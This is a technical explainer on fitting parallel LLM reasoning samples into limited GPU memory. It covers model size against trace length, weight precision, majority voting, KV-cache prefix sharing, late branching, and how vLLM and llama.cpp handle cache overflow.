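The software replaced the model's end marker with the word "Wait" whenever a trace stopped early, and prompted for a final answer at the limit. This controlled length by making every trace use its full allowance. Many traces end sooner in ordinary use, so additional samples take less memory than in these experiments.

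When the weights took up less than about 4.2 GiB, the size of Qwen3-4B at 8 bits, using more memory for a larger model improved accuracy more than using it for longer traces. At 8 bits, the 1.7B model with 6,000 tokens beat the 0.6B model with 18,000, though each took about 2.6 GiB. With weights of 4.2 GiB or more, longer traces were the better use of memory until accuracy stopped improving, and the best configurations above 10 GiB used more than 20,000 tokens.

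Whether additional samples helped depended on the same threshold. For smaller models, voting used memory less efficiently than a single trace from a better configuration. Voting improved the frontier for larger models, and the best number of samples grew with the memory budget. The best number was 4 to 7 for budgets between 16.4 and 28.9 GiB, and 8 or more for larger budgets.

The table lists some of the team's comparisons at roughly equal memory, including two other model families, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron.

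| Memory (GiB) | Benchmark | More accurate configuration | Less accurate configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-4B, 8-bit, 14,000 tokens: 61.7% | Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit, 22,000 tokens: 42.5% |
| 10.5 | LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-4B, 16-bit, 22,000 tokens: 65.0% | Qwen3-14B, 4-bit, 6,000 tokens: 26.8% |
| 6.8 | AIME 2025 | OpenReasoning-7B, 4-bit, 1 × 26,000 tokens: 61.8% | OpenReasoning-1.5B, 16-bit, 8 × 18,000 tokens: 44.4% |
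| 9.6 | AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-7B, 8-bit, 4 × 6,000 tokens: 37.1% | R1-Distill-1.5B, 8-bit, 16 × 18,000 tokens: 27.6% |
| 30.1 | AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-7B, 16-bit, 16 × 18,000 tokens: 54.5% | R1-Distill-14B, 16-bit, 1 × 14,000 tokens: 39.2% |
| 31.0 | AIME 2025 | OpenReasoning-7B, 16-bit, 12 × 26,000 tokens: 81.1% | OpenReasoning-14B, 16-bit, 1 × 14,000 tokens: 52.5% |

In the last two rows, the better configuration had longer traces as well as more samples, so voting doesn't account for the whole difference. These 7B models also store only 56 KiB per token, compared with 144 KiB for Qwen3-8B, so the same memory would hold far fewer Qwen3-8B samples.

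The exact boundaries deserve some caution because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. Kim and colleagues averaged 32 samples per question, but samples of the same question share its difficulty. Bay and Yearick treat them like members of one household in a survey. With a correlation of ρ between the results, n samples carry as much information about a benchmark average as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. They measured ρ at 0.4 to 0.6 on GSM8K and MATH, so even thousands of samples per question count as about two. At that rate, a 50% score on 30 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Comparisons between configurations on the same questions are more precise, but a user who tests two plans should still add questions before adding samples.

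The threshold also depends on the task. On MATH-500, which is easier, accuracy levelled off above roughly 3.8 GiB, the size of a 16-bit 1.7B model.

### Precision of the weights

For mathematics and code, Kim and colleagues found that 8- or 16-bit weights usually made better use of memory than 4-bit weights. Qwen3-8B at 8 bits consistently beat Qwen3-14B at 4 bits, though the two use almost the same amount of memory. The 32B model at 4 bits did worse than both the 14B model at 8 bits and the 8B model at 16 bits, despite using more memory than either.

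On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 4-bit weights were generally the better choice. The team thinks this is because knowledge depends more on the number of parameters, while mathematical reasoning may need numerical precision. Two other ways of quantising the weights gave nearly identical curves on AIME.

Low precision may also lengthen the traces. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models of 4 to 30 billion parameters can write more when their weights have fewer bits, often with more repetition. In the running example, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights increases the space for caches by 24%. If the traces also become more than 24% longer, fewer of them fit in memory than with 8-bit weights.

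### The cost of a neural verifier

Kim and colleagues also tried best-of-N with ActPRM-X, a 7-billion-parameter verifier whose weights take up 13.28 GiB. This was only marginally more accurate than voting, and at low memory budgets it could be less accurate than a single trace. Loading the verifier alongside Qwen3-8B at 4 bits would leave 3.5 GiB on the 24 GB card, which is less than one full trace uses.

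The accounting includes the verifier's memory for the whole run, although swapping the generator and verifier in and out of memory would avoid this. Still, using the verifier improves accuracy only slightly over voting, which is a reason to start with voting.

### Memory access in "Kinetics"

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, looked at processing cost instead of memory capacity. Earlier work on the trade-off between model size and sampling had counted only arithmetic, which made small models look cheap. Their formula adds the cost of reading the cache. Without the terms for the prompt, it is

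cost = 2 × N × P × L + r × N × D × L² + I × N × D × L²

Here N is the number of samples, P is the number of parameters and L is the length of each trace. D is the number of values cached per token (73,728 for Qwen3-8B), and r is the number of query heads per key-value head. I is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. The three terms represent arithmetic with the weights, arithmetic in attention and reading the cache.

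The last term dominates for long traces, and it grows faster with the length of a trace than with the number of traces. One 30,000-token trace and two 15,000-token traces fill the same amount of cache at their peak, but the two shorter traces need half as much cache reading in total.

With this cost, the team found that a user should first increase the model size to about 14 billion parameters, and only then add samples or lengthen the reasoning. Among the Qwen3 models, only the 14B and 32B versions benefited from traces of more than 10,000 tokens. The 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at accuracies below 40%. For R1-Distill, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

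### Why the thresholds differ

The thresholds of 4.2 GiB and 14 billion parameters are far apart, since Qwen3-14B takes 15.5 GiB at 8 bits. They differ mostly because the teams count resource use differently.

Kim and colleagues count the memory that weights and cache occupy, so a large model has a high total before it generates any tokens. With 16-bit weights and one full trace, Qwen3-4B needs 11.6 GiB and Qwen3-14B needs 32.1 GiB, or 2.8 times as much. Sadhukhan and colleagues count arithmetic and cache access. They leave out weight reads because they assume a data centre where thousands of sequences share each pass. On Nvidia's B200, which can perform about 290 operations per byte read, their total for a 30,000-token trace is only about 15% higher for the 14B model than for the 4B model. The two caches are almost the same size, and reading them accounts for nearly all of the total. By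 this measure, there is little reason to draw more samples from the smaller model instead of using the larger one.

The baselines differ too. Kim and colleagues measured majority voting and varied the precision of the weights, so their threshold is in bytes. Sadhukhan and colleagues measured coverage, which assumes a perfect verifier, and expressed their threshold in parameters. A perfect verifier makes extra samples more valuable and should favour small models, so it can't explain why Sadhukhan and colleagues found a higher threshold.

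For a single graphics card, memory capacity is the better guide. Sadhukhan and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to local machines, where memory is scarce and reading the weights can take most of the time. The running example falls between the two settings, because reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights once each of the four samples passes about 10,000 tokens.

Kim and colleagues' result on voting depends on their assumption that all samples run at once. If a user runs samples in rounds, adding votes takes more time instead of more memory.

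### Small models with tests as the verifier

Programming tasks with unit tests are more favourable to small models. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared eight attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one attempt by the 32B version. The software ran visible tests and chose among the programs that passed, and hidden tests then showed whether the chosen program was correct.

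| Benchmark | 7B model, 8 attempts | 32B model, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model used about 4.3 times less memory for weights and cache, and on a B200 it finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. Its 16-bit weights take up well over 4.2 GiB, so the result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' threshold, but it shows that 14 billion parameters isn't a general minimum. Even with eight attempts, the 3B model scored lower than the 32B model on two of the four benchmarks.

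Precision mattered less than in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A one-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model from 2026, needed only 2 to 4 attempts to match the single-attempt accuracy of the 16-bit original on all four benchmarks, and it used less than a tenth of the model memory. With good tests, a few extra attempts can make up for a less reliable model. If the chance of success on one attempt drops from 0.6 to 0.4, a second independent attempt raises it to 0.64.

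The coding tasks in this study needed little cache memory compared with the difference in weight memory between the models. But eight attempts with traces of 30,000 tokens each would need 33 GiB of cache on Qwen3-8B. Galanti and colleagues found another limit when the model had to write its own tests, because weak tests failed to separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

### An order of decisions for the running example

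The arithmetic of coverage and voting holds for any model. The advice on model size, precision and length rests on models from 2025, mainly Qwen3, and Kim and colleagues expect that the point where more cache beats more weights may move as models improve. For Qwen3-8B or a similar model on a 24 GB card, the evidence suggests this order:

1. Settle how to pick the answer. Reliable tests justify as many samples as time allows. With voting, a few samples bring much of the gain, and more than a few dozen are rarely worthwhile.
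2. Choose the model and its precision. For mathematics, take Qwen3-8B at 8 bits. For knowledge questions, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits is worth trying. For code with good tests, 4-bit weights leave room for more attempts, but a short trial should check that accuracy and trace length hold up.
3. Set the length limit. Start near 30,000 tokens and lower it only if a trial shows that few correct traces run that long.
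4. Fill the remaining memory with samples. Qwen3-8B at 8 bits holds three full traces, or four with a limit of about 24,600 tokens. Qwen3-14B at 4 bits holds two, which is useless for a vote, but a limit of about 28,700 makes room for three.
5. Choose the number of rounds. If one round doesn't give enough votes, run more rounds before switching to a smaller model.

Step 4 reserves the full length for every sample. If trace lengths vary as in the previous section's example, five samples at 8 bits have about a 95% chance of never overflowing the cache.

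Generation also takes longer with 8-bit weights than with 4-bit weights. At a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s, twelve full traces take at least 32 minutes at 8 bits, in four rounds of three, and at least 22 minutes at 4 bits, in three rounds of four. For mathematics, the extra precision is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the results enough to justify waiting about 45% longer for the same number of votes.

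## Storing the shared prompt once

The formula for the number of samples that fit on a card includes the prompt's cache only once. The samples can share a single copy only if the software arranges the cache in memory to allow it.

### Blocks, block tables and copies

Earlier inference engines kept each sample's cache in contiguous memory and reserved enough space for the longest trace allowed. This layout prevented samples from sharing the prompt's cache, and it left much of the reserved space empty. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues measured in 2023, as little as 20.4% of the cache memory held keys and values.

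PagedAttention borrows the idea of paging from operating systems. The engine divides the cache memory into blocks of equal size. A block in vLLM holds 16 tokens by default, which takes 2.25 MiB for Qwen3-8B. Each sample has a block table that lists the addresses of its blocks in order, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. Each block also has a count of the tables that point to it.

With four samples and the 200-token prompt of the running example, it works like this:

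1. The engine runs prefill once. The prompt fills 12 blocks and half of a 13th.
2. All four block tables point to these 13 blocks, so every counter stands at 4.
3. The first sample has to store a new token in the half-full block, which the other three samples also use. The engine copies that block, points the first sample's table to the copy and lowers the original's counter to 3.
4. The second and third samples get their own copies in the same way. By then the counter stands at 1, so the fourth sample writes into the original.
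5. Each sample now fills new blocks of its own. The 12 full prompt blocks stay shared until the last sample ends.

This technique, called copy-on-write, uses three extra blocks here, less than 7 MiB in total. In the 2023 version, looking up scattered blocks made the attention calculation 20 to 26% slower than in a highly optimised engine with contiguous storage.

### Matching prefixes automatically

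The original vLLM shared a prompt among the samples of one request, or among requests that began with a prefix the operator had defined in advance. *SGLang* (2023) introduced another inference engine, which made this sharing automatic with a method called RadixAttention. The engine keeps the caches of current and past requests in a tree, where each branch holds a run of tokens with their keys and values. For a new request, it finds the longest matching prefix in the tree, reuses that part of the cache and runs prefill only on the rest. When memory runs short, it deletes the least recently used ends of the tree first, but keeps anything a running sample needs.

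The samples therefore don't have to come from one request. A user who draws 16 samples in four rounds can reuse the prompt's cache in every round if it's still in the tree. According to *FastDC* (2026), vLLM now also has automatic prefix caching, which reuses full blocks.

The match must be exact from the first token. A timestamp or sample number at the top of the prompt prevents sharing, so any text that differs between samples belongs at the end. Caching the prompt before the samples arrive also helps, which is why an SGLang program sends the common prefix first when it splits into parallel branches. A user who submits separate requests can get the same effect by first sending the prompt with a request for a single token.

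When an agent program edits its own history, the cached prefix matches only up to the edit. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a patch to SGLang that also reuses the cache entries for text that survives after the edit, but it keeps the moved entries outside the shared tree.

### How much memory sharing saves

Suppose N samples have a prompt of P tokens and traces of T tokens each. Without sharing, the cache holds N(P + T) tokens. With sharing, it holds P + NT. Sharing therefore reduces the cache by a factor of

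N(P + T) / (P + NT)

With 16 samples, a short question with long reasoning and a long document with a shorter answer give very different results:

- P = 200 and T = 20,000: 323,200 / 320,200 = 1.009, a saving of under 1%.
- P = 30,000 and T = 5,000: 560,000 / 110,000 = 5.1.

As N grows, the factor rises toward a limit of 1 + P/T, which is 1.01 in the first case and 7 in the second. The table adds two intermediate cases and shows how many samples of Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights fit on the 24 GB card.

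| Prompt (tokens) | Trace (tokens) | Saving factor with 16 samples | Samples that fit without sharing | Samples that fit with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,000 | 1.01 | 6 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 1.28 | 9 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.88 | 6 | 11 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 5.09 | 3 | 18 |

(The last row slightly exceeds the model's native context of 32,768 tokens, so it also requires the model's context extension.)

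In the running example, with traces of 30,000 tokens, memory has room for four samples whether or not they share the prompt. Sharing saves little memory when the question is short and the reasoning is long, but it saves a great deal when the samples start from a long document or from an agent's history, which is the record of tool calls and results that the model reads before it chooses the next step.

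As a share of the unshared cache, the saving is

(N − 1) / N × P / (P + T)

Only full blocks stay shared, so a very short prompt saves less than this. Kwon and colleagues measured savings of 6.1 to 9.8% with short instructions and 16.2 to 30.5% with real chatbot conversations, where the prompts were longer relative to the outputs. Beam search, whose candidates also share generated text, saved 37.6 to 66.3% across the two datasets.

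### Reading the prompt once per step

An engine can store the prompt once and still read it many times. In standard paged decoding, each sample has its own block table, so an engine generating 16 samples reads the same prompt blocks 16 times per step, as *GraniKV* (2026) points out.

This can be slow with long prompts. When the 18 samples in the last row of the table are each halfway through their 5,000-token traces, their cache takes up 11 GB, but one decoding step reads 86 GB from it. At 1,000 GB/s, the step takes at least 92 milliseconds, including the time to read the weights, while reading the card's entire memory once would take 26 milliseconds. The chip's small on-board cache may catch some of the repeated reads, but *PAT* (2025) found that it can't eliminate them all.

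Athiwaratkun, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Bifurcated Attention*, avoided reading the prompt's cache once per sample by splitting attention into two parts. The first part stacks the queries of all samples and multiplies them with the prompt's keys in one operation, so the prompt is read only once. The second part computes attention over each sample's own trace as usual. After *t* generated tokens, a step reads P + N*t* tokens of cache instead of N(P + *t*), the same saving as for storage. In the example with 18 samples, the minimum step time falls from 92 to 17 milliseconds.

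The split doesn't change the mathematical result. Let o₁ be the weighted average of the prompt's values and o₂ that of the trace's values, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the sums of the exponentiated scores in each part. Attention over the whole text is then

(Z₁ × o₁ + Z₂ × o₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂)

Athiwaratkun and colleagues measured a speedup of more than 2.1 times for 16 samples and 6.2 times for 32 on a 7-billion-parameter model without grouped-query attention, with contexts above 8,000 tokens. With a 16-billion-parameter code model and a 2,000-token context, they could raise the number of samples from 5 to 128, which increased coverage from 59.0% to 84.6%. But when they kept only the three samples the model gave the highest average log-probability, the share of problems solved rose only from 55.2% to 58.1%, so the extra samples were of little use without a better way to choose among them.

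Later kernels (low-level GPU programs) apply the same idea to trees, where some samples share more text than others. *DeFT* (2024) groups each shared stretch of cache with all the queries that use it, and loads it once. *PAT* reports attention up to 11.7 times faster than with FlashInfer, a widely used attention library, though this figure covers only the attention part of the decoding step.

### Recent evidence from Parallel Prompting

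Zhao and Flanigan (2026), in *Read Once, Answer Many*, tested how much performance a production engine still loses by repeatedly reading a shared document. Their method, Parallel Prompting, puts many questions about one document into a single request and generates the answers side by side. A mask lets each answer attend only to the document, its own question and its own earlier tokens. They compared it with standard SGLang, which already stored the document only once.

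In tests of CodeLlama-7B with documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens and 64 to 256 questions per document, Parallel Prompting was 3.7 times faster on Nvidia's A100 and about 6 times faster on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with less bandwidth. CodeLlama-7B has a large cache because it doesn't use grouped-query attention. On Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which do use it, the speedup was only 1.3 to 1.9 times. Qwen3-8B, the running example's model, also uses grouped-query attention, so the lower range is the better guide for it.

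The gain also depended on the lengths of the document and the answers. With 16 questions about a 512-token document, the two methods were equally fast. On the A100, lengthening the answers from 128 to 1,024 tokens cut the speedup from 3.6 times to 1.9 times, partly because each answer's attention also scans the other answers' tokens before the mask discards them. On a benchmark with documents of about 20,000 tokens and answers averaging 234 tokens, Parallel Prompting was 1.26 times slower than standard SGLang with its fastest attention library.

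Traces of 30,000 tokens lie far outside the range where this method helps. It also supports only greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so it can't yet generate varied answers to the same question. In the running example with four samples, even a perfect shared-prefix kernel would save only 600 prompt-token reads per step, or about 0.1 milliseconds out of 15.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 already store a compressed cache. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of their attention, so reducing memory reads alone does little to speed it up. *TyphoonMLA* (Yüzügüler, Çelik and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the shared prompt uncompressed, which takes more memory but less arithmetic. This made attention up to 3.24 times faster on GPUs, but in the paper's worked example for a Huawei processor, it helps only with more than about 61 samples.

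### Branching after the reasoning has begun

Samples can share more than the prompt if the model generates the first part of the reasoning once and several samples continue from there. If this shared reasoning has S tokens, the saving formula still applies with P + S in place of P and T − S in place of T.

Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, tested an early version of such a split. Their method generates 2,048 tokens greedily, finds the point where the model was least confident, and draws 32 continuations from there for a majority vote. The table compares this method with voting over 32 independent traces.

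| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, independent traces | Accuracy, late branching | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 80.1% | 81.8% | −30% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 75.6% | −27% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 62.1% | 63.2% | −27% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.9% | 62.1% | −25% |

Sharing accounts for less than a third of the 30% saving in tokens, because the shared opening is at most 2,048 tokens and independent traces of Qwen3-8B averaged about 21,000 on AIME 2024. The continuations must also have been shorter. In the running example, sharing 2,048 tokens doesn't make room for a fifth sample.

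Splitting halfway through a 30,000-token trace saves much more memory, so seven samples fit instead of four. But an error in the shared half affects all seven. To see how much this matters, suppose a single sample is correct 30% of the time, a perfect verifier picks the answer, and some openings contain an error from which no continuation recovers. The three plans below all fit in the same memory.

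| Plan | Success if 50% of openings are sound | Success if 90% of openings are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 independent samples | 76% | 76% |
| 2 openings, 3 continuations each | 72% | 87% |
| 1 opening, 7 continuations | 50% | 85% |

Late branching is therefore useful when most errors happen after the split. This is less clear-cut in real traces because reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Late branches are also likely to be more alike than early ones. *Poly-EPO* (2026), a paper on training models to explore, associates early branching with different reasoning strategies.

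*Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains that extra samples add no coverage if they always fail together, and that the usual formula for coverage applies if they fail independently. Drawing several final answers from one finished trace comes close to the first case. Cutting a trace at 16 points and asking for an answer at each worked better because failures at different depths coincided less often. This raised coverage more per token than drawing either more full traces or more final answers. Because the measure is coverage, the result is most relevant to tasks with reliable tests.

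*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that tries a few short branches when the model becomes uncertain, keeps one and deletes the others. This adds little memory but produces only one trace. Larger search trees keep many branches active, and on a GPU with little memory, the order in which the engine processes them also affects memory use.

### Approximate sharing between branches

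Exact sharing requires identical text. Two recent methods relax this condition, at the risk of changing the output.

*RKSC* (Sekar, 2026) reuses one prompt's cache for a differently worded version if the model's internal vectors for the two are similar enough. In a test with 15 problems and eight phrasings, this allowed reuse in 28.6% of cases where exact matching allowed none, and generation ran 1.13 times faster than without any reuse. The reused keys and values belong to the other wording, so the result is no longer exact. The paper's accuracy table covers a separate feature that skips verification, so it doesn't show whether this reuse harms accuracy. The method also copies the cache into every branch, so it saves computation but not storage.

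Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do reduce storage in *ParVL*. Their image-and-text model processes the same tokens in four parallel streams, each with slightly different learned settings, and combines the streams before it chooses the next token. To save memory, they stored only the average of the streams' keys and values. This changes the calculation, because the streams' internal vectors differ after the first layer. Peak memory fell by 9 to 31%, but the time per sample rose by 18 to 32%. The average score over nine benchmarks fell only from 50.5 to 50.3, but the score on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, fell from 22.4 to 19.4.

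Independent samples have different words at the same position, so averaging their caches would mix unrelated text. For now, neither method helps fit more reasoning traces on a GPU.

### Checking that the samples really share storage

Some software reuses the prompt's cache but gives every sample its own copy. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, found this in a setup built on Hugging Face's Transformers library, where two specialised versions of Qwen3-1.7B answered from the same context. The software computed the context's cache only once, but Rajput checked where the data lay in memory and found no shared storage in any trial. At each step, the library joined the old cache and the new entries into a new array, which copied the whole prefix into each branch. With an 8,192-token context, peak memory was only 12% lower than without reuse, and that saving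 came from running prefill once instead of twice.

A paged engine can still store duplicate cache entries. *FastDC* adds a component to vLLM that does identical work once for several samples, but then copies the new cache entries into each sample's separate blocks.

One way to test whether an engine stores the shared prompt only once is to run a long prompt with very short outputs, first with one sample and then with several, and compare how much of the cache the engine reports as in use. For Qwen3-8B with a 30,000-token prompt and 100 generated tokens per sample, three samples should take about 4.2 GiB if they share the prompt and 12.4 GiB if they don't. This is a better test than a faster first token or a high cache hit rate, which show only that the software has avoided repeated computation. It is also better than measuring total GPU memory, which doesn't help if the engine reserves its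 whole share at startup. With a 200-token prompt, separate copies for four samples waste less than 0.1 GiB, so the test is worth doing only for long prompts.

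## What to do when the samples do not fit in GPU memory

Even when the prompt is stored only once, the GPU in the running example can hold only four full traces at a time. A user who wants 16 samples can still run them in four rounds of four, but this takes longer than running all 16 at once would.

### Running the samples in groups

Suppose N samples of T tokens each run in R rounds. If W is the size of the weights and K is the average size of one sample's cache over the whole trace, then

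minimum time = T × (R × W + N × K) / bandwidth

The second term doesn't depend on the grouping, because every new token requires a read of its own sample's cache. Each additional round adds 30,000 reads of the weights, which take about three minutes at 1,000 GB/s. The table applies the formula to 16 full traces of Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights.

| Plan | Rounds | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB card at 1,000 GB/s, one at a time | 16 | 67 minutes |
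| 24 GB card at 1,000 GB/s, four at a time | 4 | 30 minutes |
| Larger card at 1,000 GB/s, all at once | 1 | 21 minutes |
| H100 at 3,350 GB/s, four at a time | 4 | 8.9 minutes |
| H100 at 3,350 GB/s, all at once | 1 | 6.2 minutes |

Running all 16 samples at once takes about 73 GiB. A card with that much memory but the small card's bandwidth would shorten the 30-minute run by only nine minutes. The H100 is 4.8 times as fast as the small card, mostly because of its higher bandwidth (a factor of 3.35) and partly because of its larger capacity (a factor of 1.44).

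When the weights take up more memory, fewer samples fit in each round, so the full set takes longer to generate. With 8-bit weights, only three samples fit at once, so 16 samples take six rounds and at least 46 minutes, about twice as long as they would take if they all ran together.

Running samples in rounds can even save time when a reliable test picks the answer, because the user can stop after the first successful round. If each sample is correct 30% of the time, a round of four includes a correct one 76% of the time, and the user needs an average of 1.3 of the four rounds. That takes about ten minutes on the 24 GB card, less than half the time needed to run all 16 samples at once on a larger card with the same bandwidth.

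Strict rounds waste some time when traces differ in length, because three samples may finish while the fourth is still running. It's better to submit all 16 requests, cap the number that run together, and let the engine start a new sample whenever one ends. If trace lengths are spread evenly between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, the longest of four averages 26,000, so four strict rounds take about 104,000 decoding steps. A queue cuts this towards 80,000. This saves at most 2.4 minutes out of 19, since the cache reads stay the same.

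### Preemption in vLLM

A queue with too high a cap eventually fills the cache while samples are still running. vLLM then preempts a sample, as vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* describes:

1. The engine suspends the sample and frees its cache, but keeps the text.
2. The other samples continue in the freed space.
3. When enough memory is available again, the engine recomputes the suspended sample's cache from its prompt and trace, and decoding continues from there.

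Recomputation is much faster than the original decoding because all the tokens are already known, so the GPU can process them together, as it does in prefill. Recomputing a 15,000-token trace with Qwen3-8B takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, or about three seconds on a card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Decoding those tokens originally, with four samples running, took more than two and a half minutes.

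Suppose a user submits all 16 samples at once with no cap, and every trace runs to 30,000 tokens. The cache has room for about 122,000 tokens, so the engine first preempts a sample when each has written about 7,600. By the time the first four samples finish, the engine has suspended the other twelve, which have written about 158,000 tokens in total. No answers are lost, but rebuilding those caches once takes about half a minute at the same speed, and the engine would have to suspend some of the samples again.

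Instead of recomputing a suspended cache, the engine can swap it, copying it to the computer's main memory and back. The sample warning in vLLM's *Performance and Tuning*, an older guide, shows a preemption in swap mode. The current version, V1, recomputes by default because this has lower overhead in its architecture, according to vLLM. For long traces, however, swapping appears to be faster. A 15,000-token cache takes up 2.2 GB, which a 16-lane PCIe 4.0 connection can move in 0.07 seconds each way at about 32 GB/s.

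vLLM has since brought back a form of swapping as an option. Ozeri and Harnik, in *Inside vLLM's New KV Offloading Connector*, describe a component, introduced in version 0.11.0, that copies the cache to main memory. It works continuously, copying blocks as each layer finishes them, so the engine can reload a preempted sample instead of recomputing it, as *When Offloading Doesn't Offload* explains. Since version 0.22, vLLM (2026) can also keep such copies on disk or on other machines. With only a few preemptions per run, the saving is a matter of seconds.

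vLLM reports how close a run is to the memory limit. Its startup log gives the maximum concurrency, which is the cache size in tokens divided by the maximum request length, as code posted by WoosukKwon (2025) shows. In the running example, this should be just over 4. During the run, a warning that a sequence "is preempted by PreemptionMode.RECOMPUTE mode" means the cache has run out of space. For automatic monitoring, *Preemption Pressure* lists the counter `num_preemptions_total` and the gauge `kv_cache_usage_perc`.

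If preemptions are frequent, `max_num_seqs` is the first setting to lower, because it caps the number of samples that run together. Lowering `max_num_batched_tokens`, the number of tokens the engine processes in one step, also frees some memory for the cache. On vLLM's user forum, a user with a 24 GB card halved it from 32K and gained 1.68 GiB. For Qwen3-8B that would hold about 12,000 more tokens, but the gain depends on the model. Short prompts don't need a large value, and the engine can split the occasional long recomputation into chunks.

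The maximum length also needs checking. vLLM won't start if the cache can't hold a single request of that length, according to KAITO, a project for running models on Kubernetes clusters. But vLLM can also lower the limit automatically. In a log from *Can't figure out why a 4-bit model is using so much VRAM*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, it reduced the limit from 262,144 to 193,760 tokens to fit the available memory. On a smaller card, the same adjustment could cut off long traces even if no preemption occurs.

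### Slots in llama.cpp

llama.cpp, an engine widely used on home computers, handles parallel samples in *slots*, each of which runs one request at a time. The option `--ctx-size` sets the total number of tokens in the cache, and `--parallel` sets the number of slots. How the slots use the cache depends on a third option, `--kv-unified`.

Without `--kv-unified`, the server divides the total context equally among the slots. If a user sets the context to 32,768 tokens and asks for four slots, each slot gets 8,192 tokens, and any longer trace ends early. Four traces of 30,000 tokens, each with a 200-token prompt, need a total context of 120,800 tokens.

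With `--kv-unified`, all slots share the whole context, so a long trace can use space that a short one leaves free. *server : support unified cache across slots* (ggerganov, 2025) made this the default, with four slots. When the shared space runs out, the server first deletes old text from idle slots. If that isn't enough, the version ggerganov described terminates all active slots at once. He suggested that a later version could move one active sample to main memory and resume it afterwards, as an engine with swapping does.

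This makes overfilling the cache much riskier than in vLLM. With eight samples and the varying lengths assumed earlier, the chance of an overflow is about 22%. An overflow delays some samples in vLLM, but in llama.cpp it could end all eight. Unless a newer version handles overflow differently, a llama.cpp user should reserve the full length for every sample, which limits the running example to four samples.

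The defaults can also change the cache layout without the user noticing. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual page, the slots share one cache by default only when their number is set automatically, so a user who types `--parallel 4` gets a cache divided between the slots unless they also type `--kv-unified`. If the context size is unset, the server may shrink it to fit the card, to as little as 4,096 tokens by default.

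Another option, `--context-shift`, lets generation continue past the limit by discarding older tokens. It is off by default and should stay off for reasoning runs, because the server's default settings don't protect any of the prompt, so the question could be discarded.

A truncated trace usually has no final answer, so it adds nothing to a vote, and a benchmark script may count it as wrong. Truncation affects hard questions most, since they tend to have the longest traces. For each response, the llama.cpp server reports whether generation exceeded the context (`truncated`) and why it stopped (`stop_type`). A finished trace normally has the stop type `eos`, for the model's own end marker, while `limit` means the trace reached the request's token limit. A user should count the truncated traces before judging the model's accuracy.

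| Engine and problem | Effect | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, too many samples | Suspended and recomputed samples | Preemption warnings | Lower `max_num_seqs` |
| vLLM, length limit too low | Traces end early | Finish reason "length" | Raise `max_model_len` and run fewer samples |
| llama.cpp, divided context | Traces end at the slot's share | `truncated` is true | Set `--ctx-size` to slots × full length |
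| llama.cpp, shared context | Server terminates running samples | Warning "failed to find free space in the KV cache" | Use fewer slots or a larger context |

### Keeping running samples in main memory

One option is to keep all 16 samples running and offload the excess cache to main memory, which is often larger than GPU memory on desktop computers. Local engines already offload weights that don't fit on the card. *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (2026) notes that in ordinary interactive use the cache often takes only hundreds of megabytes, so it usually stays with the processor that computes attention. With parallel reasoning traces, however, the cache is much larger than the weights.

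The connection between the GPU and main memory is the bottleneck. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts PCIe 5.0 at 64 GB/s, about 2% of the bandwidth of a data-centre GPU's own memory. A GPU can read 50 GB from its own memory in 15 milliseconds, but needs 800 milliseconds to fetch it from main memory.

In the running example, 16 samples at 15,000 tokens each have 35.4 GB of cache. About 18 GB fits on the card. The other 17.3 GB has to cross the bus at every decoding step, because generating each new token requires reading its sample's whole cache. At 32 GB/s, the transfer takes about 0.54 seconds. On a card with enough memory for all the data, the step would take 0.04 seconds.

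Over the full 30,000 tokens, the transfers alone would take about five hours, compared with 30 minutes for running the samples four at a time without offloading. A PCIe 5.0 connection would halve the transfer time. Best-of-N and majority voting do not need offloading, because their samples are independent and can be generated in successive batches.

Offloading a few long samples can also slow down the short ones. *PulseInfer* (2026) examined two systems, PQCache and InfiniGen, that keep most of the cache in main memory and fetch only the blocks that seem important for the next token. When any request in a batch needed data from main memory, the whole batch waited. Requests under 8,000 tokens that ran alongside long ones took five times as long per token as they did without offloading.

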